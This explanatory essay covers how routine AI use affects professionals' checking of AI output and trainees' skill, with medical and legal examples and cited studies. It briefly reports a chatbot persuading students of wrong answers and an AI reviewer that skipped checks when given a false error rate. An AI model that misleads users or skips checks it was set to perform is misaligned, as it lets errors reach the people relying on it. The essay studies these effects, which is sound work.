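# How routine AI use affects experts' checking and trainees' skill

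## Why checking AI output depends on expertise

People in medicine, law, software and many other fields now use artificial intelligence (AI) to suggest diagnoses, draft documents and write code. AI systems make mistakes, and employers count on users to catch them. Checking, or verification, means any effort to find out whether an output is right before relying on it. How well checking works depends on how often people do it and how much they know about the subject, and routine use of AI may change both.

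An emergency physician sees a breathless patient. Based on the notes and test results, a decision-support tool lists pneumonia as the most likely diagnosis. If she agrees, she starts antibiotics and sends the patient to a ward, where other doctors may find over the next two days that the problem was heart failure. By then she has finished her shift and treated dozens of other people. Unless someone tells her, she will never learn that the tool was wrong, or that she was wrong to accept its suggestion.

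The cause of breathlessness is hard to diagnose early, with or without a computer. *The urgent need for patients' diagnoses and outcome feedback* (Kästner, Lücker and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of more than 1,000 patients treated by emergency physicians in Brandenburg, Germany, before reaching hospital. The physicians' suspected diagnosis differed from the discharge diagnosis in over 20% of cases. Among breathless patients, a suspicion of pneumonia was correct in 17 of 53 cases, and a suspicion of cardiac decompensation (a sudden worsening of heart failure) was correct in 50 of 94.

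### Why the outcome so rarely comes back

Outcome feedback is later information that shows whether an output or a decision was correct. A programmer whose code crashes gets this feedback in seconds, but emergency clinicians get little of it. Strauss, Morgan and colleagues (2022), in *A Patient Outcomes–Driven Feedback Platform for Emergency Medicine Clinicians*, interviewed 11 clinicians and surveyed 24 physicians at two American emergency departments. Twenty of the 24 physicians learned about outcomes by manually opening patients' records. The news that reached clinicians unprompted was mostly bad. "I get feedback if someone complains or dies," one said. When the researchers asked 12 clinicians to estimate their recent patients' outcomes, the group underestimated the number of deaths and overestimated how many patients had needed more intensive care.

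German emergency doctors seem to hear somewhat more about what happens to their patients. In Kästner and colleagues' survey of 428 ambulance-service staff, 57.5% of emergency physicians said they occasionally or frequently learned about a patient's further treatment. The figure was far lower among paramedics and technicians, ranging from 14.3% to 29.2% depending on the group. Of the 321 respondents who heard anything, 298 had asked hospital staff themselves. Neither study is strong evidence about emergency care in general, since one was small and the other drew most of its respondents from a single German state. In both, however, clinicians generally learned what had happened by seeking out the information. Strauss and colleagues point out that clinicians tend to follow up cases that already struck them as difficult. A physician is therefore unlikely to follow up a case that looked easy because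 the tool's answer matched her first impression.

Other kinds of work lack feedback for other reasons. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) notes that financial or career advice may take a long time to prove right or wrong. A failed business decision has many causes, so the person who made it cannot be sure the AI was to blame. Some historical and political questions never get a decisive answer. A decision can also prevent anyone from collecting the evidence that would test it. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) gives the example of college admissions, where a college never sees how the applicants it rejected would have done.

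Jones and colleagues also measured how much the missing feedback matters. They had undergraduates answer 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discuss five of them with an AI chatbot instructed to argue for a particular answer. Over the first four discussions, the chatbot argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. Participants who saw the correct answer after each discussion learned whether to trust the chatbot. They sided with the reliable chatbot 67% of the time and with the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers treat the two chatbots as equally persuasive. Even with feedback, a chatbot that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 61% of participants in the experiment where the last question was one they felt unsure about.

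### How knowledge stands in for feedback

A person who will never learn the outcome can still judge the output. The physician knows that pneumonia often causes fever and a cough, and that swollen ankles and trouble breathing when lying flat suggest heart disease. She can compare the tool's suggestion with what she has seen, return to the bedside to look for a sign that would distinguish the two diseases, or look up a guideline. *Artificial intelligence and deskilling in medicine* (Monteith, Glenn and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes checking as comparing the output with outside sources and the staff's own knowledge, and adds that less experienced clinicians may accept an AI's decisions without question.

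The undergraduates who argued with a chatbot had little relevant knowledge. In a trial run of the questions, students got 47% right, about what they would get by guessing. The experiment therefore shows what happens when people have neither feedback nor expertise, and provides little evidence about how specialists would fare. Chatbots and human advisers were more persuasive when they argued for the truth, but only with participants who had been confident in their first answer, which hints at what knowledge contributes.

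Lu and Yin studied how far people rely on a model when they have some confidence in their own judgement but get no feedback. They asked online workers to predict whether one person at a speed-dating event would want to see the other again, and showed them a computer model's prediction for each pair. People usually feel sure of their answers on the kind of cases used for the first 20, and the model matched the usual human answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of these, depending on the group. Participants never learned the correct answers. On the next ten cases, the earlier level of agreement affected how far they relied on the model, so in effect they had judged it by treating their own confident answers as correct. In a second experiment, the researchers disclosed the model's overall accuracy on the first 20 cases, and participants then went mostly by that figure.

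An answer key of this kind is only as reliable as the person's own judgement. If the physician and the tool both tend to overlook heart failure in younger patients, she will take each case they both miss as further evidence that the tool works. Lu and Yin warn of this error and of the reverse, in which people rely too little on a model that is strong where they are weak.

Expertise also has limits. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level specialists to check claims in long AI-written research reports. The reports answered questions the specialists had posed themselves, in fields where each had published as a first author. The researchers included hidden test claims that they already knew to be true or false, most of which contained an error they had planted. The specialists knew there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them, but they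 judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly.

The specialists' accuracy rose to 90.9% over four further rounds, in which AI agents disputed the existing verdicts with evidence and the specialists ruled on each dispute. A single claim in such a report can take hours to verify, so the poor first score probably reflects limited time and attention as well as gaps in knowledge. The specialists were much better at settling specific disagreements than at searching a long text for mistakes unaided, though they still had to judge which side had the better evidence.

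### Checking less and being less able to check

An error gets past the physician if she does not check, or if she checks and fails to recognise it. Discussions of AI use often run these together, although one concerns behaviour and the other skill. A simple product keeps them apart:

share of errors caught = share of outputs checked × share of errors recognised when checking

Suppose an AI tool gives 100 wrong diagnoses in a year. A physician who checks 90% of its suggestions and recognises 80% of the errors she checks will catch 72. If habit reduces her checking to 45% but her skill stays the same, she will catch 36. She will also catch 36 if she still checks 90% but recognises only 40% of the errors. The two problems need different remedies. A lighter workload or a well-placed reminder might restore the checking, whereas lost skill takes practice to rebuild. Researchers who count only the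 missed errors cannot tell which problem she has.

The product is accurate only if people check right and wrong outputs equally often. But a skilled physician looks harder when something seems off, so skill affects which outputs people check as well as what they find.

Experts can also notice a fault without acting on it. *EduPanel* (2026) describes an AI system that scores teaching videos, and tests how far experts agreed with its outputs. Their agreement averaged 2.73 for planted errors and 3.85 for correct outputs, so they could often tell the difference, yet they rarely revised their own ratings. Keeping one's own rating can be the right response to a bad suggestion, so this result does not mean that errors got through. Measuring only what experts recognise, or only what they change, would therefore give an incomplete account of how they check AI output.

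Without outcome feedback, the physician can't easily notice either decline. If she catches 36 errors instead of 72, she doesn't feel the difference, because she thought nothing was wrong in the 36 additional cases she missed.

### The vocabulary of skill loss

Research on automation and on medical education has produced separate terms for these failures. The table applies each to the breathless patient.

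| Term | Meaning | In the emergency department |
|---|---|---|
| Automation complacency | Monitoring an automated system less closely than its error rate and the stakes warrant | The physician glances at the suggestion and moves on, because the tool has seemed right all week |
| Automation bias | Following an automated recommendation over contrary evidence, or failing to act because the system gave no alert | She sees the swollen ankles and treats for pneumonia anyway |
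| Deskilling | Loss of a skill that a person once had | She used to recognise heart failure at the bedside and no longer does so reliably |
| Never-skilling | Failure to build a skill because AI did the work during the period of learning | A junior colleague has always started from the tool's list and cannot draw up one of his own |
| Mis-skilling | Learning an AI's errors as if they were facts or good practice | The tool underrates heart failure in younger patients, and the colleague now does so too, even without it |

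Complacency and automation bias describe how people behave while using AI. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) divides automation bias into omission, where a clinician misses a problem because no alert appeared, and commission, where a clinician abandons their own correct judgement for the system's wrong advice. The three skill terms describe what a person can do, which shows most clearly in unaided performance, meaning how well they do the task without AI.

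The terms deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling reached a wide medical readership in August 2025, when a review in the *New England Journal of Medicine* listed them among the risks of handing complex reasoning to AI. The review, *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025), took the terms from earlier work and focused on how senior doctors should supervise trainees who use AI. It cites a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed wrong answers from a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. That figure measures the ability to check answers and does not by itself show that AI had weakened anyone's training. Two months later, *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance* (Berzin and Topol, 2025) used the same three terms in *The Lancet*.

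Deskilling is a much older term. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025) traces the classical idea to Harry Braverman's 1974 work on how employers break jobs into standard tasks that need less expertise. The paper also uses the term "upskilling inhibition" for the loss of opportunities to develop new or advanced skills. This overlaps with never-skilling but is somewhat broader, since a qualified specialist can also miss the chance to advance. The paper's systematic search found 22 publications on AI and deskilling in medicine, all of them interview studies, reviews, essays or opinion pieces. Some of their writers thought over-reliance on AI caused deskilling, while others thought deskilling caused over-reliance.

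Writing in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Ke and colleagues proposed three processes behind never-skilling, including a failure to learn when an output needs checking. Monnerat's *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education* calls their account a risk model and a research agenda, and notes that direct causal evidence in clinical trainees is still lacking. Trainees who have not developed their own reasoning may be unable to spot a flawed assumption in an AI's answer, and BMJ's *Don’t let AI steal your first thought* (2026) concludes that oversight then becomes fragile.

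*AI In Dental Education* points out that mis-skilling can happen at any stage of a career. Someone who is mis-skilled may check every AI output carefully and still approve the errors, because they learned those errors as correct.

### Three claims about routine use

The worry about routine AI use comes down to three claims, which can be true or false independently of one another.

1. Experienced users check less as accepting becomes a habit. A fall in checking is not enough to prove this, because a user who has good evidence that a tool is reliable may sensibly check it less. Calibrated reliance means relying on an AI to the degree that its real reliability and the stakes justify. The claim concerns habituation, a fall in checking that comes from repetition itself.
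2. Professionals perform worse without AI after a period of using it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where experienced doctors had a slightly lower detection rate for precancerous growths after a period of working with AI.
3. Trainees who learn with AI may never acquire the skill. The fair comparison here is with similar trainees who learned without AI, since a beginner has no earlier level of skill to lose.

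Each kind of evidence for these claims has limits. Theory can explain why and under what conditions skill would decline, but not by how much in any real workplace. Experiments can establish cause because researchers control who gets the AI and where it errs, though most last hours or weeks and use simplified tasks. Usage records cover months of real behaviour, but a quick approval may come from a careless user or from a good one with an easy case. Before-and-after studies measure professionals at their actual work, where staff, patients and workload may change along with the technology. Results from different settings are also hard to compare. Cottingham (2026), in *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education*, contrasts the colonoscopy finding with a report that radiology residents made fewer errors after working with AI, and quotes a researcher who considers the two studies not really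 comparable. Surveys record what people believe about their own checking and skill, and these beliefs may be wrong, as when emergency clinicians misjudged how many of their own patients had died.

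## Theory: why people check a reliable system less

Whether a fall in checking is careless or sensible depends on what another check would gain the user and what it would cost.

### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose a paralegal uses an AI tool to summarise contracts. Whether she should check a summary depends on the chance that it contains an error (p), the chance that she would catch the error if she checked (d), the loss if an error gets through (L) and the cost of the check (c). Checking pays when

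p × d × L > c

Suppose 5% of the summaries contain a serious error, and she catches 80% of the errors when she looks. A missed error takes 100 minutes to fix later, and a check takes 2 minutes. Each check then saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 100 = 4 minutes, twice the time it takes. If a new version of the tool cuts the error rate to 1%, the same check saves only 0.8 minutes, and she would do better to skip it. She breaks even at an error rate of 2.5%.

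*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who decides how long to search a draft for an error, with each further minute less likely than the last to find one. In the paper's main example, an error takes five minutes on average to find, ten minutes to repair, and 600 minutes to deal with if it is missed. Checking is not worth the time once fewer than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. Above that threshold, the worker should spend less time checking as the tool improves, by just enough that 0.85% of drafts still go out with an error. A better tool therefore makes the work faster but no more accurate, until it is good enough to need no checking. The 0.85% figure holds exactly only for this search pattern and drifts under the others Lijo tried.

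People do respond to the effort and reward involved, at least in simple tasks. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies with 731 participants, most of whom solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Participants accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers when a correct answer earned them more money. They also accepted fewer on hard mazes when they were shown an explanation of the AI's answer, which was much less work to check than solving the maze. Explanations made no difference on easy mazes, where solving the maze took little more effort than checking the explanation.

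The rule can also give different answers for different people. The paralegal spends her own time on a check, while her firm or its client bears much of the loss from a missed error. If she bears only 40 of the 100 minutes, a check is worth 1.6 minutes to her and she has reason to skip it. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) analyse this conflict mathematically in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. In their model, a worker who misjudges nothing can still check so little that her employer is worse off than before it introduced AI. A slightly weaker ability to spot errors can also switch a worker in the model from verifying the AI's output to passing it on unread.

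### How missed errors make a tool look better

To apply the rule, the paralegal needs to know the error rate, but she sees only the errors she catches. If she checks a share v of the summaries, she catches errors in p × v × d of all summaries and misses errors in p × (1 − v × d). Unless someone tells her about the missed errors, she may mistake the rate at which she catches errors for the true error rate. The table shows this for 1,000 summaries, 50 of which contain an error.

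| Share she checks (v) | Share of errors she recognises (d) | Errors caught | Errors missed | Error rate she infers | What she thinks a check is worth | What a check is really worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 36 | 14 | 3.6% | 2.9 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 62.5% | 80% | 25 | 25 | 2.5% | 2 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 50% | 80% | 20 | 30 | 2% | 1.6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 90% | 50% | 22.5 | 27.5 | 2.25% | 1.1 minutes | 2.5 minutes |

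When she checks 90% of the summaries, she underestimates the error rate but still thinks a check is worth more than the 2 minutes it takes, so she keeps checking. When she checks half, she thinks a check is worth only 1.6 minutes, so she stops. The threshold is 62.5%, which comes from setting p × v × d × d × L equal to c. Once she has stopped, she catches no errors, so the tool appears flawless to her even though it gets one summary in 20 wrong.

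A busy month could start this. If deadlines push her from checking 90% of the summaries to checking half, the tool will seem to have improved, and she'll see no reason to resume her old routine once the deadlines have passed.

A loss of skill can have the same effect. In the last row of the table, she still checks 90% of the summaries but recognises only half of the errors. A check is actually worth 2.5 minutes, enough to justify making it, but she values it at 1.1 minutes and stops checking. Even if she doesn't realise her skill has slipped and assumes she still catches 80% of the errors, she values a check at 1.8 minutes and stops.

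People who check a reliable system less may well not realise it. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, collected 527 accounts from researchers who had used AI to help write code. The researchers' confidence in their evaluation of the output was not reliably related to the checks they described. It was more closely related to their confidence in the tool and in themselves.

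### What the example leaves out

The numbers are only illustrative, and the loop depends on the paralegal mistakenly dividing the errors she caught by all the summaries, including those she never checked. If she divided by the summaries she did check, she would find 40 errors per 1,000 checks, whether she checked most of the summaries or a random few. Multiplying that 4% by the 100 minutes each caught error saves gives the correct value of 4 minutes per check, and she doesn't need to know p or d to calculate it.

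Research on memory gives some reason to expect the mistake. *What is coded into memory in the absence of outcome feedback?* reports three experiments in which people learned the outcomes of only some cases. The results supported the idea that people remember the other cases as having had the outcome they thought most likely. Someone who accepts a summary without checking it presumably thinks it is probably right, so they may later count it as a success. But Elwin, Juslin and colleagues (2007), in *Constructivist Coding*, found that people who learned from selective and biased feedback performed no worse for it. Filling the gaps with guesses may do little harm when the guesses are good. Neither paper tested people who were deciding whether to check an AI.

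The example also assumes that the paralegal learns of errors only through her own checks. In a real firm, a colleague or client would report some of the errors she missed, and each report would raise her estimate of the tool's error rate. On the other hand, the example assumes that she starts with no opinion of the tool. In a study by Jones and colleagues, students who debated questions with a chatbot tended to rely on it heavily from the beginning, and relied on it less only after seeing evidence that it was wrong. A user like that may never check often enough to discover the true error rate.

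A check also provides information, which the rule leaves out. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models when people should pause to confirm the work of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks in many steps. It argues that as agents make fewer errors, checks become less useful for catching mistakes and more useful for keeping the user's trust accurate. The paralegal therefore has a reason to keep checking a few summaries even when a single check takes more time than it saves.

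A worker needs many error-free checks to justify stopping altogether. In Lijo's example, a worker would have to check 352 drafts in a row without finding an error to be 95% confident that the error rate was below 0.85%. By the same method, the paralegal would need about 150 error-free checks in a row. Stopping too early also loses more time than checking for too long. In Lijo's model, a worker who underestimates the tool's error rate by a factor of ten can lose nearly five times as many minutes as one who overestimates it by the same factor.

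### Bainbridge's ironies

So far we have assumed that the paralegal could check well whenever she chose to. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge doubted that people who supervise automation can do this. At the time, computers were taking over the routine control of chemical plants and aircraft, and operators stayed on to watch for faults and step in when something went wrong. Engineers had installed the computer because it did the job better than the operator, and then asked the operator to check that it was working properly.

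She gave two reasons why this wouldn't work, one of which was limited attention. Laboratory studies of watchkeeping had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails, and operators will not monitor equipment well after it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

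The other reason was that the computer could consider more factors than the operator, and do it faster, so nobody could check in real time that it was following its rules correctly. At best the operator could judge whether its decisions looked acceptable, and if the plant had brought in the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it was unclear how far the operator's judgement could be trusted. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She thought that if people had to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by a method and at a speed that people could follow, even if that was less efficient.

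Later writers have mostly agreed with her. *The Ironies of Automation Still Going Strong at 30* looked at case studies from three fields and found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. *The Sustained Attention Paradox* (2025) argues that nobody can stay perfectly vigilant, whatever their expertise or motivation, and that designers should plan for lapses instead of trying to prevent them through training.

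The comparison with today's AI is imperfect. Bainbridge's operators watched a continuous process and might wait weeks for a fault, whereas the paralegal has a finished text that she can read when she likes, with the contract beside it. We can't infer from the half-hour limit on watching a quiet display how well she will read her fortieth summary of the day. Bainbridge's second reason applies more directly to her, since an AI tool can summarise a long contract much faster than she can read it.

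### Complacency as divided attention

Complacency also appears in people who, unlike Bainbridge's operators, have too much to do. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. A pilot who is steering by hand and managing fuel while a computer watches the engines will look at the engine display less often, because the computer seems to be handling that job. This can happen even if she isn't lazy and never decided to trust the computer.

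Workload also fits the cost-benefit rule, because a check takes time the user could spend on other work. Suppose a check takes the paralegal two minutes and saves her four. On a quiet afternoon, it is worth making. If it makes her miss a deadline, it might set her back the equivalent of five minutes, and it is no longer worth making. She can therefore check less in a busy week even if her opinion of the tool hasn't changed. If workload is the whole explanation, her checking should recover when the week is over.

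To call infrequent monitoring complacent, we need a standard for how much is enough. Bagheri and Jamieson, in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, worked out how often an operator in a flight simulation should ideally look at each task, and applied this standard to data from an earlier experiment. Participants whose automation had constant, high reliability monitored inefficiently, but they became more efficient over time, which is hard to explain if complacency was the problem. The ideal pattern of monitoring was the same however reliable the automation was. In the paralegal's case, though, a more reliable tool needs less checking, so whether reliability should matter seems to depend on the task and on how the model weighs the downsides of checking too much or too little.

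Repetition might also reduce checking without people deciding whether checking is worth the effort. *A Connectionist Model of Complacency and Adaptive Recovery Under Automation* describes a computer simulation of an operator whose behaviour emerges from a network of simple connected units. The simulation reproduces the usual decline in monitoring and the finding that people monitor better if they get manual control back from time to time. This explanation is closer to habituation than the others are. The simulation shows that such a mechanism could produce the decline, but not that it does so in people.

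### Telling calibrated reliance from habituation

If the paralegal's checking has fallen from 90% to 40%, looking at when she still checks is one way to find out whether habit is the cause.

She should check more when the stakes are higher. Suppose the tool's error rate is now 2%. A check on a routine contract saves 1.6 minutes on average, so she can reasonably skip it. If she would lose 1,000 minutes to an error in a merger agreement, a check saves 16 minutes on average and she should make it. A user who accepts the tool's output out of habit would approve both documents equally quickly.

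Most of the evidence here comes from experiments that use money to raise the stakes. The maze-solvers accepted fewer wrong answers when accuracy paid more. In *AI Advice Suppresses People's Willingness to Say "I Don't Know"* (2026), people asked for AI advice less often when money was at stake. The money also made their answers more accurate when advice was available.

In *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025), 52 online participants diagnosed an invented bone disease in pictures of virtual creatures, with help from an AI that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Some heard that the disease was mild and that they could earn a small bonus, while the others heard that it was life-threatening and that they could lose a larger bonus. The second group took longer over each decision but accepted more of the AI's mistakes. The study was small and its participants were not experts, but it shows why time spent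 is a poor measure of checking, since the second group would have seemed more careful if researchers had recorded only the time.

Checking should also recover after the user finds an error, but how far depends on what she knew before. One bad summary should change her mind considerably if she has checked only 20, but barely if she has carefully checked 2,000. People who run into more errors do seem to check more. *Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) surveyed AI users in Kenya and Nigeria and found that 91.5% of those who had trouble with unreliable or locally irrelevant answers said they verified outputs, compared with 80.8% of the others. These answers were self-reported, and people who verify more will also find more errors, so the causation could run in either direction.

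After the recovery, a calibrated user will check less again as she completes more checks that find nothing wrong. Summaries she accepted without checking give her no new evidence, so if they alone reduce her checking, she has either fallen into a habit or is counting unchecked work as correct.

Telling her the tool's true error rate is one way to separate those two. If she has only underestimated it, she should start checking again, whereas a habit would probably persist. Lijo ran a version of this test on an AI reviewer that checked financial briefs, 30% of which contained a planted error. When told the true rate, the reviewer looked up figures in every brief and let no errors through. When told the rate was 3%, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The reviewer was following costs written into its instructions, so the result doesn't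 show how people would behave, but the same design would work with people.

Finally, people who check less should check the riskiest outputs. Suppose that 200 of the paralegal's 1,000 summaries cover complicated contracts and 40 of these contain an error, while the 800 simple ones contain only ten errors in total. Checking a complicated contract saves 16 minutes on average. Checking a simple one saves 1 minute, which is less than the check takes. She should therefore check only the 200 complicated ones, which reduces her overall rate of checking from 100% to 20%. She would catch 32 of the 50 errors, compared with eight if she chose 200 summaries at random.

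Researchers can use records of real use, such as code review logs, to test whether people aim their checks in this way, provided they have an independent measure of risk. The paralegal needs such a measure too, because the contracts that the tool is more likely to get wrong may not be the ones she finds difficult. If she judges by how well a summary reads, she will miss the errors in the most fluent summaries.

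## Theory: how skill forms and fades

The paralegal's chance of recognising an error when she checks, which we have treated as fixed so far, depends in practice on what she has learned from earlier contracts. The way she works can therefore raise or lower it.

### What expert intuition needs

An experienced checker often senses that something is wrong before she can say what it is. Psychologists long disagreed about how far to trust that feeling. Gary Klein studied fire commanders and other professionals whose quick judgements were usually good, while Daniel Kahneman ran experiments in which quick judgements went badly wrong. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein set out to identify where they disagreed and found that they mostly agreed.

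They treat intuition as recognition. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. They had seen enough sick babies to recognise the signs, much as anyone can see that a friend is tired. Skill of this kind develops under three conditions:

- The situation offers regular cues. A building that is about to collapse in a fire probably gives early signs of it. Public information gives no such signs of where a share price will go, because traders would already have acted on them.
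- The person gets enough practice. Chess masters need an estimated 10,000 hours, though a child learns to tell dogs from cats with far less.
- Feedback comes quickly and leaves no doubt about what was right.

Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He felt their tongues to confirm it, without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called environments with such misleading feedback "wicked".

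Expertise is also uneven. An auditor may be skilled with accounts receivable but much less skilled at spotting signs of fraud, and she can't reliably judge from her own confidence where her skill ends. Medicine generally offers fairly regular cues, but emergency physicians rarely learn how their patients fared. Their intuition was therefore probably uneven before AI arrived, which matters when researchers compare it with their intuition afterward.

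### What AI removes and what it could add

According to *Never-Skilling* (Oakley, 2026), a learner turns practice into knowledge by predicting what will happen, finding out what did happen and adjusting her mental model of the subject. If an AI tool's diagnosis is already on the screen, she makes no prediction of her own and so has none to correct.

A trainee's first attempt at diagnosing chest pain can involve considering many causes. BMJ cites an American study of more than 42 million emergency visits for chest pain, in which only 5.1% of patients had acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart) and more than half had a cause unrelated to the heart. The trainee has to think of the possibilities before she can narrow them down. If AI always provides the list, she gets practice comparing diagnoses but not coming up with them.

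Effort also affects how well people learn. People generally remember material better after trying to recall it than after rereading it, even though recall is slower and produces more mistakes at the time. Psychologists call obstacles that improve learning "desirable difficulties." *The AI Expertise Paradox*, in Issues in Science and Technology, uses the similar term "productive struggle" for work that requires explanation, error correction and reasoning under uncertainty. People may therefore learn less from practice when a tool makes it easier.

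AI can also take over work that teaches very little. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* distinguishes offloading, in which AI looks up facts or handles administration, from outsourcing, in which it does the clinical reasoning. Offloading can free attention for harder thinking. But the same task may be offloading for one person and outsourcing for another. Summarising a patient's notes is a chore for a senior doctor, but a beginner may learn from it which details matter.

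AI could add practice and feedback. Nan Liu, who wrote about never-skilling with Ke and colleagues, told Cottingham that AI could give students far more cases than any single hospital could, along with instant feedback. A physician who never hears what happened to her own patients could work through old cases with known outcomes. The outcomes are essential because, if the software only compares her diagnosis with its own, the feedback will be fast but sometimes wrong. In that wicked environment, she would learn the software's mistakes along with everything else, which is a route to mis-skilling.

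### How skills fade without use

Professionals can lose a skill by not using it. Bainbridge argued in 1983 that plant operators' manual skills deteriorate without use, and that people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. An experienced operator who has spent years watching a computer may therefore have become inexperienced. She added that the first people to supervise automated plants relied on skills they had learned by running plants by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

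Skill with rare problems is likely to fade first. Suppose the emergency physician sees 500 breathless patients a year, of whom 200 have pneumonia and ten have a rare disease. If she starts accepting the tool's suggestion for 90% of patients, she still diagnoses about 20 cases of pneumonia a year unaided, but only about one case of the rare disease. A study that measured her overall accuracy without AI could easily miss a decline in her ability to diagnose the rare disease.

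Checking can itself be practice if she forms her own view before she looks at the tool's. In that case, checking less weakens her skill as well as letting errors through, and the lost skill can lead her to check even less, as it did for the paralegal. She may avoid this spiral if she sees some patients without the tool, or teaches students and has to explain her reasoning. *Deskilling dilemma* attributes the danger to continuous over-reliance without reflection or critical appraisal, not to every use of AI.

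None of this theory gives a rate of decline. People tend to relearn an old skill faster than they first learned it, so a rusty professional is in a better position than a trainee who never acquired the skill.

### Whether checking takes the same knowledge as doing

A trainee who can't do a task might still be able to check it. Whether this is true matters a lot if professionals are to become supervisors of AI. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) quotes a prediction that doctors will matter less for the facts they know than for their ability to challenge and override AI output.

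Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Kahneman and Klein mention a puzzle that asks for one word to go with "dive", "light" and "rocket". Few people quickly think of "sky", but everyone can see that it works. Similarly, the chess champions Fischer and Kasparov saw patterns that other grandmasters missed, but those grandmasters could recognise that the champions were right once someone led them through the position.

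A contract summary is harder to check than the puzzle because the summary may contain no sign of an error. If it leaves out a clause that lets the other side cancel at a month's notice, nothing in it will look wrong. The paralegal will notice the omission only if she reads the contract or knows that such contracts usually contain that clause, and she would need much the same knowledge to write the summary. The chess example also concerns good moves, but a fluent argument for a bad answer can persuade people too, as the misleading chatbot did in Jones and colleagues' experiments.

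Checking therefore seems to take less skill than doing when there is a quick and decisive test, such as adding up a column of figures. It seems to take about as much skill when the checker has to know what is missing. Even an easy test helps only the people who use it. In another puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. When asked what the ball costs, about half the students at top American universities say 10 cents, although that would make the total $1.20.

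### Never-skilling as a risk model

In a 2026 *Nature Medicine* article, Ke and colleagues apply these ideas to medical trainees. As Cottingham reports, they propose that never-skilling most likely occurs through three processes.

| Process | What goes wrong | How it might look in a junior doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Competency acquisition failure | AI supplies the answers, so the trainee never has to develop clinical reasoning | He cannot draw up a list of possible diagnoses alone |
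| Calibration deficit | The trainee does not know when to trust an output and when to verify it | He double-checks a sound suggestion and accepts a wrong one |
| Metacognitive erosion | The trainee does not step back to monitor his own reasoning and recognise uncertainty | He feels as sure of a diagnosis he copied as of one he worked out |

Researchers could detect a failure to acquire competence by giving trainees an exam without AI. To detect a calibration deficit, they would give trainees both right and wrong AI outputs and see which ones they check. To detect metacognitive erosion, they would compare trainees' confidence with their accuracy. Trainees who learned without AI would have to take the same tests for comparison, because overconfidence is common among people who have never used it. Kahneman and Klein concluded that even experts are poor at telling their correct intuitions from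 their faulty ones.

Ke and colleagues also describe "false proficiency", which OnlineMedEd, a medical education company, summarises as competence that lasts only while the AI is present. A supervisor who sees only finished notes and correct diagnoses cannot tell false proficiency from real skill. Oakley therefore considers never-skilling more insidious than ordinary deskilling.

One of the theories behind the article supports a more mixed conclusion. According to Greengrass, Ke and colleagues draw on the expertise reversal effect, in which guidance that helps beginners becomes redundant or disruptive once they have built up the relevant knowledge. Taken alone, this effect is a reason to give beginners more help. The worry about never-skilling depends on the further claim that AI gives trainees finished answers instead of guidance. Greengrass adds that an experienced clinician can be a beginner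 when faced with an unfamiliar disease, so the same person may need help with some cases and not others.

All this remains a risk model: Ke and colleagues have not shown that AI produces these effects in clinical trainees.

### Why firms may train fewer experts

Trainees also need someone to employ them while they learn. In 1964 the economist Gary Becker explained that employers are reluctant to pay for skills that workers can take elsewhere, because a rival can hire the trained worker without having paid for the training. *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (2026) points out that firms trained juniors anyway because they needed people to do entry-level work, and the juniors learned from doing it. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* gives the example of a law firm that can bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour, which helps pay for the training. If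 AI reviews the contracts, the firm has less reason to hire the associate.

AI may also make the associate more valuable once she is trained. In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo work out when this second effect is large enough to protect her career. They divide the output of a fully trained person by the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above *e* (about 2.72), careers are at least as profitable as they were before AI. For instance, if the novice's work is worth $100,000 a year, a trained lawyer's work would have to be worth about $272,000. Below that threshold, seniors have less knowledge left to sell, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could eliminate the career path. The model assumes that juniors cannot pay for training up front or get it by promising to pay later, as Kim (2026) explains in *Are Apprentices an Endangered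 Species?*

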